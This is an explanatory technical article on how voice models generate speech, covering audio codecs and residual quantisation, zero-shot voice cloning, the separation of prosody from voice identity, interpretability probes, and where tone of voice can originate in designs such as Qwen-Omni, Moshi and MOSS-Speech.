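# Interpreting speech generation in voice models: codec tokens, prosody and voice identity

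## How a voice model turns text into a voice

A voice model is a neural network that produces speech. Some voice models read supplied text aloud, which is called text-to-speech. Others hold a spoken conversation and produce both the words and the sound. Text-to-speech systems once had a single voice each. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes how engineers recorded one talker in a laboratory for hundreds of hours, built a system from the recordings, and had to record somebody else to get a second voice. Current systems learn from tens of thousands of hours of speech by thousands of talkers. With about three seconds of audio from a person who was not among them, they can speak new sentences in that person's voice.

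Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as whole numbers. The speech-token model, a transformer (the type of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), takes in these text tokens and a short reference recording and predicts a sequence of speech tokens. Each speech token stands for a few hundredths of a second of sound. An acoustic decoder then turns the speech tokens into a waveform that a loudspeaker can play. Where the voice, emotion and rhythm each take shape in this process depends heavily on what the speech tokens contain.

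### Codecs and residual vector quantisation

Language models predict sequences of symbols from a fixed list. Raw audio produces sequences too long for a transformer to process feasibly. One second of speech, sampled 16,000 times at 16 bits per sample, becomes 16,000 symbols from a list of 65,536. A neural audio codec compresses sound into a shorter sequence of discrete tokens and rebuilds sound from them.

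The codec has an encoder, a quantiser and a decoder. The encoder converts the waveform into a much shorter sequence of vectors, one for each slice of sound, or frame. The quantiser replaces each vector with the nearest entry from a fixed list of vectors, the codebook, and that entry's position in the list is the codec token. The decoder looks up the entry for each token and generates an approximation of the original waveform. Engineers train all three parts together, penalising the codec when the rebuilt sound differs from the original and when a second network can distinguish it from a real recording.

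A single codebook soon becomes impossibly large. Zeghidour, Luebs and colleagues (2021), in *SoundStream*, work through the case of a codec that has 6,000 bits to spend on each second and produces 75 frames in that time. Each frame gets 80 bits, so one codebook would need 2<sup>80</sup> entries, far more than any computer can store. They turned to residual vector quantisation, an older idea from signal compression that codes each vector in levels. The codebook at level 0 gives a rough match. The codebook at level 1 encodes the error that remains, level 2 encodes the error that remains after that, and so on. With *z* for the vector, *C<sub>k</sub>* for the codebook at level *k*, and *r*<sub>0</sub> = *z*, the procedure at each level is

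$$q_k = \arg\min_{c \in C_k} \lVert r_k - c \rVert, \qquad r_{k+1} = r_k - q_k,$$

and the decoder receives the sum of the chosen entries, $\hat z = q_0 + q_1 + \dots + q_{K-1}$.

For example, suppose we encode the single number 0.83 instead of a vector, with {0, 0.5, 1} as the first codebook and {−0.2, 0, 0.2} as the second. The nearest entry in the first codebook is 1, which leaves a residual of 0.83 − 1 = −0.17. The nearest entry to −0.17 in the second codebook is −0.2. The decoder adds the two entries and gets 0.8, an error of 0.03, compared with 0.17 from the first codebook alone. These two codebooks, with three entries each, can represent nine different values. In SoundStream, eight codebooks of 1,024 entries store a total of 8,192 vectors, which can be combined in 2<sup>80</sup> ways.

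The same toy codebooks show why later tokens are hard to interpret in isolation. The value 0.74 is slightly closer to 0.5 than to 1, so its code is 0.5 plus 0.2. The value 0.76 is slightly closer to 1, so its code is 1 minus 0.2. These two almost identical inputs get opposite corrections at level 1 because a correction's meaning depends on the entry before it. Anyone looking for a "pitch token" or an "anger token" in a list of codec tokens has to account for this dependence.

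The size of the code follows from a formula that *Probing Low Frame Rate Degradation in Neural Audio Codecs* (2026) sets out: frames per second, times the number of codebooks, times the base-2 logarithm of the codebook size. Take Mimi, the codec that the French laboratory Kyutai built for its conversational model Moshi and that many later studies examine. According to *Moshi* (2024), Mimi produces 12.5 frames a second, each covering 80 milliseconds, with 8 codebooks of 2,048 entries. Since 2,048 is 2<sup>11</sup>, each token takes 11 bits, and

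12.5 × 8 × 11 = 1,100 bits per second.

The same sound as an uncompressed file, at 24,000 samples a second and 16 bits a sample, takes 384,000 bits a second. The number of codebooks in Mimi is adjustable, and eight is one setting. *Llama-Mimi* (2025) notes that the released version supports up to 32, and each extra codebook adds 137.5 bits a second and slightly improves fidelity.

Compression at this rate makes speech sound less natural, though prediction reduces naturalness more. In *Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System*, Ohashi, Iizuka and colleagues (2025) adapted Moshi to Japanese and asked listeners to rate naturalness from 1 to 5. Real recordings scored 4.46, the same recordings encoded and decoded with Mimi scored 3.90, and speech generated by the adapted model with the same codec scored 2.67. Mimi had no extra training on Japanese, so the 3.90 may understate how natural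 speech can sound after passing through a codec.

### Semantic and acoustic tokens

A codec that only has to reconstruct sound puts into its first level whatever reduces the error most, which can be a mixture of speech sounds, pitch, speaker and microphone. Yang (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Audio Generative Modeling*, points out that residual levels are therefore ordered by capacity, not necessarily by meaning. This was a problem for early models that continued speech by predicting SoundStream tokens alone. Their pronunciation stayed plausible for a while, but what they said became incoherent, because one stream of tokens had to carry both the sentence and the acoustic detail.

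Researchers distinguish two types of token. Semantic tokens are learned mainly to represent what is said, usually with the help of a speech model such as WavLM, which learns from unlabelled recordings. Acoustic tokens are learned mainly to represent how the recording sounds. Semantic tokens track the linguistic content closely but can't reconstruct good audio by themselves. Acoustic tokens can, but they make the linguistic content harder to predict. AudioLM, a speech-continuation system, addressed this by generating a whole sequence of semantic tokens first and then generating acoustic tokens to match.

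Mimi puts both types of token into one codec. During training, its designers used distillation to push the level 0 tokens towards WavLM's internal representation of the same audio. This made level 0 better at distinguishing speech sounds but made the rebuilt audio worse, because all the later levels had to correct whatever level 0 had missed. The designers therefore split the quantiser so that a separate chain of seven residual levels encodes the acoustic detail in parallel with level 0, and the decoder adds the outputs. As a result, levels 1 to 7 do not encode the error left by level 0, as they would in the textbook scheme.

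The names "semantic" and "acoustic" describe the tokens only loosely. *Probing the phon\* representations of the Mimi codebooks* (2026) explains that "semantic" here refers to a representation that stays fairly stable when the acoustics change and that a language model can predict easily, not strictly to the meaning of words. *Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?* (2026) measures what the acoustic levels carry and concludes that the split is less clean than Mimi's designers first proposed.

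### Three ways to generate the tokens

A second of English speech corresponds to roughly three or four text tokens. Mimi encodes the same second as 100 audio tokens, using eight levels at 12.5 frames a second, so five minutes of speech takes 30,000 tokens. Predicting them one at a time with a large network is too slow for live conversation. Designers avoid this delay in different ways, and their choices also determine how much of the voice the speech-token model has to produce.

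CosyVoice 2, from Alibaba, uses a small language model to predict one stream of tokens from the text and relies on a strong decoder for the rest. In *CosyVoice 2*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2024) built the tokeniser by inserting a quantiser into the middle of a speech recogniser and training the recogniser to transcribe speech through that bottleneck, so the tokens have to carry enough information to recover the words. The quantiser rounds each of a handful of numbers to the nearest integer in a small range and reads the results as the digits of a single token, with no learned codebook. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) lists 6,561 possible tokens for this tokeniser at 25 tokens a second, or about 317 bits a second, less than a third of Mimi's rate.

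The missing detail comes from flow matching, a method for turning random noise into data in a few steps. The target is a mel spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has in each band of frequencies over time. In training, the network receives points on the straight line between a noise sample *X*<sub>0</sub> and a real spectrogram *X*<sub>1</sub>,

$$X_t = (1-t)\,X_0 + t\,X_1,$$

and learns to predict the direction of travel, *X*<sub>1</sub> − *X*<sub>0</sub>. To synthesise speech, it starts from fresh noise and follows its own predictions for ten steps, with the speech tokens and information about the target speaker as guides. A vocoder, a network that generates sound waves from spectrograms, finishes the job. The layout is still current. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) describes the same sequence of language model, flow matching and vocoder at half the token rate. Its developers also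 trained the tokeniser to recognise emotions and speakers, so its "semantic" tokens probably carry more of the voice than those of CosyVoice 2.

The low-latency version of Qwen3-TTS, also from Alibaba, uses a codec that follows Mimi's design, with 16 codebooks. A large backbone predicts only the token for codebook 0 in each frame, and a small attached module generates the other 15. In the version with 0.6 billion parameters, the backbone has 28 layers and the module has 5. Because the tokens already contain the acoustic detail, a light convolutional decoder can produce the waveform, and the first sound can leave the system after 97 milliseconds. The Qwen Team also built a version with one codebook and a flow-matching decoder, which must wait for 16 tokens before it can produce any sound and needs 138 milliseconds at the same model size. Moshi similarly uses a large transformer to move through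 time and a small one to move through the codebook levels. When Ohashi and colleagues trained a Japanese version of Moshi, they followed the original recipe and weighted errors on the semantic token a hundred times more heavily than errors on the acoustic tokens, so the levels meant to carry the sound of the voice had little influence on what the training optimised.

A single backbone can also produce all the levels. Boson AI's *Higgs TTS 3*, a model with about 4 billion parameters, predicts tokens from 8 codebooks at 25 frames a second, or about 2,000 bits a second, without a second network for the finer levels. It staggers the levels in a delay pattern. In the simplest form, each step outputs the level 0 token for the current frame, the level 1 token for the previous frame, the level 2 token for the frame before that, and so on. Each level can then depend on coarser tokens from earlier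 steps, and the sequence is only a few steps longer than the number of frames. After generation, software realigns the levels and passes them to the codec's decoder.

Conversational systems also generate the text of their reply. Either one model writes the text and a second speaks it (the Thinker and Talker design), or the system predicts the text in time with the audio tokens (an inner monologue).

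### How a few seconds of audio set the voice

Zero-shot voice cloning means imitating a voice from a few seconds of audio, without training on that speaker. The network's weights do not change. Jurafsky and Martin explain the procedure through VALL-E, a Microsoft system whose training data held speech from more than 7,000 people. The user supplies a recording of about three seconds together with its transcript. Software places that transcript in front of the new text and converts the recording into codec tokens. The model then receives those tokens as though it had just generated them itself, and continues. Formally, it looks for the continuation *c* that maximises

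$$\prod_t p(c_t \mid c_{<t},\, P,\, x),$$

where *P* is the tokenised recording and *x* is the combined text. In the training data, a recording that begins in one voice nearly always goes on in that voice, so the most probable continuation is more speech by the same person.

By the same logic, a clone copies more than the voice. The most likely continuation of a sad recording is also sad, and that of a recording from an echoing room keeps the echo. VALL-E's developers found that it preserved the emotion and acoustic surroundings of the reference recording. A transcript of the recording also helps, because it shows the model how the speaker's sounds correspond to written words. Boson AI tells users of Higgs that adding the transcript markedly improves the clone.

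Another method uses a network trained to recognise speakers to condense the recording into a single vector, called a speaker embedding, and gives the model that vector. Qwen3-TTS supports both methods. The embedding is convenient for live use, but the Qwen Team reports that giving the model the recording and its transcript preserves prosody better.

CosyVoice 2 uses the reference audio in two places. The language model's sequence begins with the reference tokens, from which it takes accent, prosody, emotion and style. The flow-matching decoder receives a speaker embedding and the reference spectrogram, from which it takes timbre, the tone colour that distinguishes two people singing the same note. During training, Du and colleagues hid the final 70 to 100 per cent of each spectrogram so that the decoder learned to complete a recording from its opening. In the first CosyVoice, they also gave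 the language model a speaker embedding. They removed it in the second because they found that it contained language and manner of speaking as well as identity, and made the prosody less natural.

Developers usually measure a voice clone by speaker similarity, the cosine similarity between speaker-recognition embeddings of the clone and of a real recording. *Kanade* (Huang, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that CosyVoice 2 scores 0.96 on one set of recordings and 0.66 on another, so a similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing the benchmark.

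### Prosody, voice identity and the choice between them

Prosody is the pitch, loudness, timing and pausing of speech, apart from its words. Researchers usually track changes in pitch using the fundamental frequency (F0), the physical measure closest to the pitch people hear. Voice identity is the set of qualities that let a listener or speaker-recognition model tell whose voice it is.

Prosody and voice identity have to be inferred from the same sound. A high F0 may come from a person with a high voice or from a person with a low voice who is alarmed, and a few seconds of audio may not be enough to tell which. Speaking habits make the two even harder to separate, because a characteristic drawl or a rising end to every sentence is prosody by definition but also helps friends recognise the speaker.

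Engineers usually separate voice identity from prosody by relying on the fact that identity stays constant through a sentence while prosody changes. A codec can therefore store identity in one vector for the whole utterance and leave the changing part to the tokens. Huang and colleagues tested how well existing codecs of this kind separate the two by training classifiers to identify the speaker from each part. For a codec called FACodec, the classifier identified the right speaker 76.8 per cent of the time from the content tokens, which are supposed to leave identity out, and 0.3 per cent of the time from the vector that is supposed to hold it. The 25-token-per-second version of their own codec, Kanade, separated the two as intended, with 0.3 per cent accuracy from the tokens and 78.6 per cent from the vector.

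Even Kanade's separation is incomplete. On the easier task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same person, its tokens alone gave an error rate of 36.2 per cent, where guessing gives 50. The tokens were designed to retain prosody, so some of the remaining speaker information may be prosody. Cruder ways of removing speaker information can also lose prosody. When Huang and colleagues made tokens by plain clustering of WavLM's features, the pitch contour of the rebuilt speech correlated with the original at 0.67, against 0.88 for Kanade. *Phonological Tokenizer* (2026) gives some grounds for optimism, because its tokens supported emotion recognition better than the alternatives in the comparison while containing little information about the speaker.

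The codecs inside widely used voice models were not built to separate words from voice. Huang and colleagues combined Mimi's level 0 tokens from one recording with the remaining levels from another speaker's recording and decoded the result. The output was close to the second recording, including its words. A clean split would have produced the first speaker's sentence in the second speaker's voice.

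It matters who or what determines these qualities, because people act on them. They recognise relatives and colleagues by voice, and they judge urgency and sincerity by tone. A user who supplies the reference recording chooses the voice, and a few seconds from a public video can be enough to impersonate someone. A company that ships a fixed set of voices makes that choice itself and can be held responsible for it. But a model can also derive a manner of speaking from the conversation so far, or even start speaking in the user's voice, without anyone having chosen it. The available safeguards differ between these cases. Boson AI's licence for Higgs prohibits cloning without consent, but it can't stop someone who ignores it, since the weights are free to download. The model's page showed more than 237,000 downloads in a month. A technical safeguard would have to act on the part of the system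 where the voice forms, and finding that part requires looking inside the network.

### Tools for looking inside

At every token position, a transformer holds a list of numbers, called activations, which each layer updates in turn. In the smaller Qwen3-TTS, the list has 1,024 numbers. Most research on how voice models work internally uses one of four methods to read or alter these lists.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as high pitch or a British accent, from the activations at one layer of the model. If the probe works on speakers who were not in its training data, that layer contains information about the property, but the model may not use it.

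Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. For example, researchers run the model once with a cheerful reference recording and once with a sad one, then copy an activation from the cheerful run into the same place in the sad run. If the sad speech turns cheerful, that activation helps cause the emotion.

A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations while it speaks, to change the output. To make speech angrier, for example, they commonly average the activations over many angry recordings, subtract the average over calm ones, and add a multiple of the difference. A larger multiple has a stronger effect, but one that is too large garbles the speech.

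A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It learns the dictionary without labels, so it can find properties that nobody thought to look for. Researchers then have to work out what each feature stands for, usually by listening to the recordings that activate it most.

*Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models* (Diwan, Harwath and Choi, 2026) applied probes, steering and sparse autoencoders to six systems, including CosyVoice 2, Qwen3-TTS and Higgs, and found that the methods can disagree. Random directions in the activations worked well as inputs to a probe, but adding those same directions during speech generation changed almost nothing. The results also depended on each system's design. Probes of the CosyVoice 2 language model recovered duration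 and speaking rate well, but they recovered loudness and the frequency make-up of the sound less well than probes of the other systems did. One would expect this of a model that leaves timbre to a later decoder, so a study of only the language model in such a system will miss part of the voice.

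## What published designs show about who sets the tone of voice

The simplest way to build a spoken assistant is to connect three separate systems: a speech recogniser transcribes the user, a language model writes a reply, and a text-to-speech system reads it aloud. Engineers call this a cascade. Suppose a user asks the assistant the same question four times and the language model finally writes "I'm fine". A person might say those words with irritation, but the text-to-speech system receives only the words, so the repeated questions don't affect how it says them.

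The same reasoning applies to every design, because a component can respond only to what reaches it. Let *S* be the speech, *W* the words of the reply and *H* everything else inside the language model. If the speech component receives only *W*, then

$$p(S \mid W, H) = p(S \mid W),$$

and nothing in *H* can affect the tone unless it changes the words. Technical reports describe which components are connected, so they show which influences are possible. They are better at ruling influences out than at confirming them. A missing connection blocks an influence, but training can leave an existing connection unused.

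### What the Talker receives in four versions of Qwen-Omni

Alibaba's Qwen-Omni models accept text, images, audio and video, and reply in text and speech. All four versions have a Thinker that writes the reply and a Talker that speaks it, but what passes between them has changed.

In the first version, the Talker receives both the Thinker's text tokens and the hidden representations, the activations from which the Thinker chose those tokens. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) gives a reason for each. The Talker starts speaking before the Thinker has finished writing, so it needs some indication of the tone and attitude of the words to come, which the hidden representations carry implicitly. But these representations group words by meaning rather than sound, so "sofa" and "couch" might have almost the same representation, and the Talker also needs the token to determine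 which word to pronounce. With this design, a leaning towards annoyance inside the Thinker could reach the Talker before any word of the reply revealed it.

The acoustic decoder in Qwen2.5-Omni, which uses flow matching, works from much less context, four blocks of speech tokens at a time (the current block, two before it and one after). It can't respond to something the user said a minute earlier unless the Talker has already put that response into the tokens.

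The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a Talker that no longer receives the Thinker's text representations. The Talker still receives the text of the reply and the earlier conversation, along with audio and visual features. The Qwen Team says it removed the text representations because, for text, tokens and embeddings carry effectively the same information. It kept the audio and visual features because some speech must match what the system has heard or seen. For example, a spoken translation should preserve the original speaker's prosody and timbre.

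The change also lets other software, such as a safety filter or a document-retrieval tool, edit the Thinker's text before the Talker speaks it. In the earlier design, if a filter replaced the words, the Talker could still receive hidden representations computed for the original ones. Separating the two models also lets each have its own system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation. For example, the developer can ask the Thinker for short answers and the Talker for a warm voice.

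The argument that tokens and embeddings are equivalent is hard to reconcile with the earlier report, which valued the hidden representations because they indicated the tone in advance. The argument holds for a token's entry in an embedding table, which is just another way of writing the token, but a deeper representation also reflects the conversation around the token. A Talker that receives the same conversation could in principle work out the same information, but it would have to repeat the Thinker's computation with a much smaller network. In Qwen3-Omni, the Talker has 3 billion parameters and uses 0.3 billion for each token, while the Thinker has 30 billion and uses 3 billion. The Talker may also lack some of the Thinker's instructions. If a developer instructs only the Thinker to play a short-tempered character, the Talker has to infer the temper from the words.

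A safety filter on the text also leaves part of the path unchecked. It can remove an insult, but it can't detect whether the Talker will say "I'm fine" kindly or with contempt, and the audio and visual features bypass it. According to the Qwen Team, these features come from the Thinker. If the Thinker's layers have already processed the user's recording when the features are extracted, the features could include an interpretation of the user's mood. They would not include the states the Thinker forms while writing its reply. The documentation isn't fully consistent on this point, because in the caption to the system diagram the Talker still receives "high-level representations directly from Thinker".

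The next version kept the separation. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) lists the Talker's inputs as past text tokens, multimodal representations and the text of the current reply as it arrives. The Talker's system prompt can now contain a written description of a voice, or codec tokens from a recording, which allow zero-shot voice cloning. Whoever writes the prompt can therefore set the tone directly. A recording of an irritated person would probably pass on some of the irritation along with the voice, for the same reason that a continuation of a sad recording tends to be sad.

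Qwen3.5-Omni also changes how text and speech tokens alternate. A method called ARIA puts both into a single sequence and, at every point, keeps the ratio of speech tokens to text tokens at or below the ratio for the whole utterance. For example, if an utterance has 5 text tokens and 30 speech tokens, the ratio is 6, so at most 12 speech tokens can appear before the third text token. The Qwen Team introduced ARIA to prevent skipped words and mispronunciations. It gives the Talker no information about how a sentence will end, so the tone of the opening words still depends on the context.

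*Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) describes a Talker inherited from Qwen3.5-Omni, with the same kind of system prompt and the same use of ARIA. It is vaguer about how the Thinker and Talker connect. The Talker learns to adapt to "rich contextual representations from Thinker", which may or may not include text representations. These are probably still absent, since the Qwen Team reports no change to the inherited inputs.

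In this version, the Thinker influences the Talker in a different way, through training. The developers first fine-tune the Thinker to match human preferences, then use reward signals from it to train the Talker by reinforcement learning. If those rewards were higher for cheerful speech, the Talker would tend to sound cheerful in every later conversation, whatever the two models exchanged at the time. For Qwen3.5-Omni, the developers trained the Talker more directly, on human annotators' choices between speech samples.

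### One time step in Moshi

Moshi produces text and speech in one network. Its large temporal transformer has 7 billion parameters, and its small depth transformer, which generates the audio tokens within each 80-millisecond step, has only six layers. As *Moshi* sets out, a step in a live conversation works like this:

1. The temporal transformer receives 17 tokens from the previous step: one text token and eight audio tokens that Moshi produced, and eight audio tokens from the user's microphone. The model looks up a vector for each token and adds the vectors together.
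2. Using this sum and its record of earlier steps, the temporal transformer computes a context vector of 4,096 numbers.
3. A single linear layer converts the context vector into probabilities for 32,000 possible text tokens, and the software samples one.
4. The depth transformer receives the context vector and the chosen text token. It predicts the semantic token, then the seven acoustic tokens one by one, each depending on the tokens already chosen in that step.
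5. Mimi's decoder converts the audio tokens into sound.

With *z<sub>s</sub>* for the context vector at step *s*, *w<sub>s</sub>* for the text token and *a<sub>s,k</sub>* for the *k*-th audio token, the probability of everything Moshi produces in that step is

$$p(w_s \mid z_s)\,\prod_{k=1}^{8} p(a_{s,k} \mid z_s,\, w_s,\, a_{s,1},\dots,a_{s,k-1}).$$

Descriptions of Moshi give different numbers of audio tokens per step. *RetroThinker* (Shih, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives eight, while *Human-1 by Josh Talks* (2026), which describes a Hindi version, gives sixteen. Both are right, because the model learns to predict eight tokens for its own speech and eight for the user's. In a live conversation, the software ignores the predictions for the user and uses their real audio instead.

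The acoustic tokens also lag one step behind the semantic tokens. At step 20, the small depth transformer produces the semantic token for frame 20 and the acoustic tokens for frame 19. The large temporal transformer therefore receives each frame's semantic token before the model generates the matching acoustic tokens. Moshi's developers found that a delay of one or two steps greatly improved the generated speech. With the delay, the depth transformer also doesn't have to match the acoustic detail to the speech sound by itself.

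Moshi's text token and audio tokens both depend on the context vector, so the same internal state can make the word "fine" likely and make it sound sharp. A text filter would have less control in Moshi than in Qwen3-Omni. It could replace a text token before the depth transformer used it, but the depth transformer would still receive a context vector computed before the replacement.

### What the inner monologue leaves undecided

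Moshi's text stream, its inner monologue, determines when words are spoken as well as what they are. Speech takes many more steps than text has tokens, so most of the stream is padding, about 65 per cent in English conversation. Each word appears at the step where it begins, and a special token just before it marks the end of the padding. If "I'm" starts at step 10 and "fine" at step 16, the words begin 480 milliseconds apart. A resentful pause between them would show up as extra padding. Developers can make Moshi start talking by forcing the end-of-padding token, and Shih, Raj and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* that forcing padding keeps it silent.

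The text stream doesn't determine the pitch, loudness or voice quality of each word, or any sighs and laughs. One choice from 32,000 text tokens carries at most 15 bits, and English speech uses three or four text tokens a second, so the text carries at most roughly 45 to 60 bits a second. Moshi's audio tokens carry up to 1,100. Some of the difference is detail that no listener would notice, and the semantic tokens partly repeat what the text has already fixed. Even so, the same text stream allows a great many ways to say "I'm fine".

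The relative timing of text and audio determines which of them controls the content. If the text runs two seconds ahead, the audio follows it and the model works as a text-to-speech system. If the audio runs ahead and the software supplies real recordings, the text follows and the model becomes a speech recogniser. Kyutai could switch between the two by changing this delay, with the same architecture and training data. In conversation the delay is zero, so Moshi begins to say "I'm" before it has chosen "fine". An irritated tone that spans both words has to come from the context vector or from the audio Moshi has already produced, which it receives as input at the next step. Accidental sharpness in the first word could therefore carry over into the second.

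The text stream can also hold words that Moshi never says. Shih, Raj and colleagues fine-tuned Moshi to write its reasoning there while its audio stayed silent, sometimes before the user had finished the question. A developer could in principle train it to write notes on delivery there too, such as "sound patient". These notes would make part of the choice of tone readable, provided the audio followed them.

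Moshi's usual voice comes from its training rather than a reference recording. For the last stage of training, Kyutai generated more than 20,000 hours of synthetic conversation. Moshi's side always had the voice of one actor, who had recorded monologues in over 70 speaking styles, while the user's side had a randomly chosen voice in each example. According to Kyutai, this made it almost certain that Moshi would keep its own voice, with no further control at run time. In some scripts, the user asked for an angry voice or a pirate's. Kyutai picked the requested voice and the subject independently, so Moshi had to learn to take its tone from the request, even when that tone didn't suit the subject.

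### A design without text guidance

*MOSS-Speech* (2025), from the OpenMOSS Team in Shanghai, describes a model that predicts speech tokens without first writing the reply as text. The team argues that text guidance limits expression because laughter and hesitation have no natural written form. Their network starts from Qwen3-8B, a text model with 36 layers. The first 32 layers handle text and speech together, then the network splits into two four-layer branches. One branch predicts text tokens and the other predicts speech tokens.

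The team chose where to place the split by comparing an earlier 28-layer model's internal representations of the same sentences in speech and in writing. The two became more similar over roughly the first 11 layers, stayed fairly close for the next 14, and diverged in the last three. The team concluded that the final layers specialise in one kind of output. In MOSS-Speech, an irritated tone could originate in the shared layers or in the speech branch, and it would reach the speech tokens without passing through a written reply.

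The tokens are a tighter constraint on tone. MOSS-Speech uses one codebook at 12.5 tokens a second and 14 bits a token. That makes 175 bits a second, less than a sixth of Mimi's bitrate. The team trained the encoder only on speech recognition, which rewards keeping the words but doesn't directly reward keeping the tone. Removing the text stream therefore doesn't guarantee that tone gets through. Some of it probably does, because CosyVoice 2 takes prosody and emotion from reference tokens produced by an encoder trained in much the same way. A flow-matching decoder adapted from CosyVoice 2 then restores the timbre.

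Text also shaped the tone of MOSS-Speech during training. The team had GPT-5 rewrite written questions and answers for speech and suggest suitable emotional tones, then passed the results to text-to-speech systems. The assistant had one consistent voice in most of this material. The finished model can generate speech without generating text first, but it learned its tone as an assistant partly from GPT-5's suggestions.

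### Where the irritation in "I'm fine" could come from

The table below lists, for each design, the components that could make "I'm fine" sound irritated. The tone also depends partly on chance in every design, because the software samples from a range of probable tokens.

| Design | Components that could supply the irritation |
|---|---|
| Cascade | The language model, through wording or punctuation; the text-to-speech system, through its settings, reference recording or learned habits |
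| Qwen2.5-Omni | The Thinker, through its wording or hidden representations; the Talker, through its response to the conversation or learned habits |
| Qwen3-Omni | The Thinker, through its wording or the audio and visual features; the Talker, through its own system prompt, the conversation or learned habits |
| Qwen3.5-Omni and Qwen3.8-Omni | The same components as in Qwen3-Omni, with a voice description or recording in the Talker's prompt as a further source |
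| Moshi | The temporal transformer, through the context vector, the wording or the pauses; the depth transformer, through its choice of audio tokens |
| MOSS-Speech | The 32 shared layers; the four speech layers; to a lesser extent the flow-matching decoder, through the quality of the voice |

The final decoders of Moshi and the later Qwen models probably don't set the tone of voice, because they rebuild sound from tokens that already contain the acoustic detail and receive nothing else about the conversation.

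Every other entry in the table is only a possibility. Training strengthens a connection when using it improves the model's predictions, so the training data offer some clues about which connections matter. The fine-tuning data for MOSS-Speech contained answers written from the text of the question, with voices added afterwards. Fine-tuning therefore did little to train the network to react to an irritated voice when the words were neutral, although it may have learned to do so earlier from millions of hours of real speech. Moshi's synthetic conversations explicitly trained it to change its tone on request. An earlier training stage, which used 2,000 hours of real telephone calls, was better suited to teaching it to react to tone that nobody mentions.

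The case is somewhat stronger for Qwen2.5-Omni, whose Talker learned from a large collection of dialogues with spoken responses. The stated aim was to match prosody and emotion to the context, but a Talker could do that by relying mostly on the words. One could test this by keeping the text fixed at "I'm fine" and replacing the audio features of a patient user with those of an angry one. If the speech stayed the same, the Talker would not be using the audio features, at least for this sentence.

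## What codec tokens contain: probing and resynthesis

If Moshi or one of the later Qwen-Omni models generates "I'm fine" in an irritated tone, the codec tokens must already encode that tone, because the decoder has no other source for it. Researchers look for such properties by training a probe to predict them from the tokens, or by altering some of the tokens, decoding the result and listening to what changed.

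### Duration, pitch and speech sounds in Mimi

For *Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?*, researchers made 1,029 versions of the sentence "He arrived on time", varying only the last syllable's pitch (100 to 490 hertz), length (10 to 390 milliseconds) and glissando (the glide in pitch within the syllable). They encoded every version with Mimi and kept the 64 tokens covering that syllable (eight frames at eight levels). For each version, a classifier found the other versions with the most similar tokens and predicted the most common value among them.

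The classifier got the duration right 92.3 per cent of the time, the pitch 15.5 per cent and the glissando 8.1 per cent. In a separate test on TIMIT, a collection of sentences read by 630 Americans, it identified the phone (speech sound) in a frame from that frame's eight tokens 68.3 per cent of the time.

The fourfold difference between Mimi's phone and pitch accuracies doesn't measure how much better it stores phones, because the accuracies come from different recordings and from choices among different numbers of answers. Steps of 10 hertz give 40 possible pitches, so a random guess would be right about 2.5 per cent of the time, and 15.5 per cent is roughly six times better than that. The scoring also gave no credit for near misses, so predicting 210 hertz for a syllable at 200 counted as an error, just as predicting 400 would have.

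Duration and pitch had about the same number of possible answers, so comparing their scores is fairer, but the researchers give a simple explanation for the high score on duration. Mimi produces a token every 80 milliseconds, so a longer syllable fills more tokens. A classifier can do well by detecting where speech ends and silence begins, even if no token represents rhythm itself. The last two frames were the most informative, which fits this explanation.

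The pitch score probably understates how much pitch information the tokens contain. The classifier treated tokens as unrelated labels, so it counted two tokens that sound almost the same as a complete mismatch. Sadok, Hauret and Bavu (2025), in *Bringing Interpretability to Neural Audio Codecs*, show how much the method matters. They selected tokens from the codec SpeechTokenizer that occurred with one vowel, and plotted the codebook vectors to see whether high-pitched and low-pitched ones formed groups. They found no pattern apart from one small cluster at the second level. They then trained a transformer to read whole sequences of tokens from all levels together. It recovered the pitch contour with an average error only 41 per cent larger than that of a similar network working from a detailed spectrogram. The pitch information was in combinations of tokens, as one would expect from residual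 coding.

### Replacing the first level

Mimi's designers trained level 0 to carry the linguistic content, so removing it should destroy the words. The researchers behind the 1,029 sentences replaced the level 0 tokens of a recording with arbitrary numbers between 1 and 100. To them, the result sounded very similar to the original.

*Probing the phon\* representations of the Mimi codebooks* tested how replacing level 0 tokens affects intelligibility. Every level 0 token in eight sentences by a single speaker was replaced with one constant value, and a speech recogniser transcribed the results. Its word error rate was 19.4 per cent on the original recordings, 49.3 per cent after an ordinary pass through Mimi, and 70.1 per cent with level 0 replaced. Replacing only one token made no difference. Level 0 therefore contributes to intelligibility, though a listener who already knows the sentence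 may not notice the loss. The evidence is thin because the recogniser already got about half the words wrong when Mimi's tokens were unchanged.

The speech survives as well as it does because Mimi's split quantiser lets levels 1 to 7 carry most of a recording alone. When Huang and colleagues joined one speaker's level 0 tokens to another speaker's remaining levels, the word error rate, measured against the first speaker's sentence, was 120 per cent. (It can exceed 100 because extra words count as errors.)

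Probes also find speech sounds at every level. A common measure is phone-normalised mutual information,

$$\mathrm{PNMI} = \frac{I(\text{token};\ \text{phone})}{H(\text{phone})},$$

the fraction of the uncertainty about the phone that disappears once the token is known. The follow-up study of Mimi reports 0.84 for level 0 and between 0.56 and 0.67 for the other seven.

Those values are probably too high. They come from two sentences, read by 58 and 55 speakers, with only about 2,000 tokens per level for each sentence. With so few tokens, many occur only once or twice and appear to predict their phone perfectly by chance. When the researchers shuffled the level 0 tokens at random, the measure was still 0.22 for one sentence and 0.29 for the other. They report no shuffled values for the later levels, where speech uses more distinct tokens, so chance matches are more likely. Huang and colleagues,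 who also used TIMIT, obtained 0.63 for level 0. Still, Sadok and colleagues found considerable linguistic content in Mimi's later levels by a different method, comparing its tokens with those of HuBERT, a speech model that learns from unlabelled audio.

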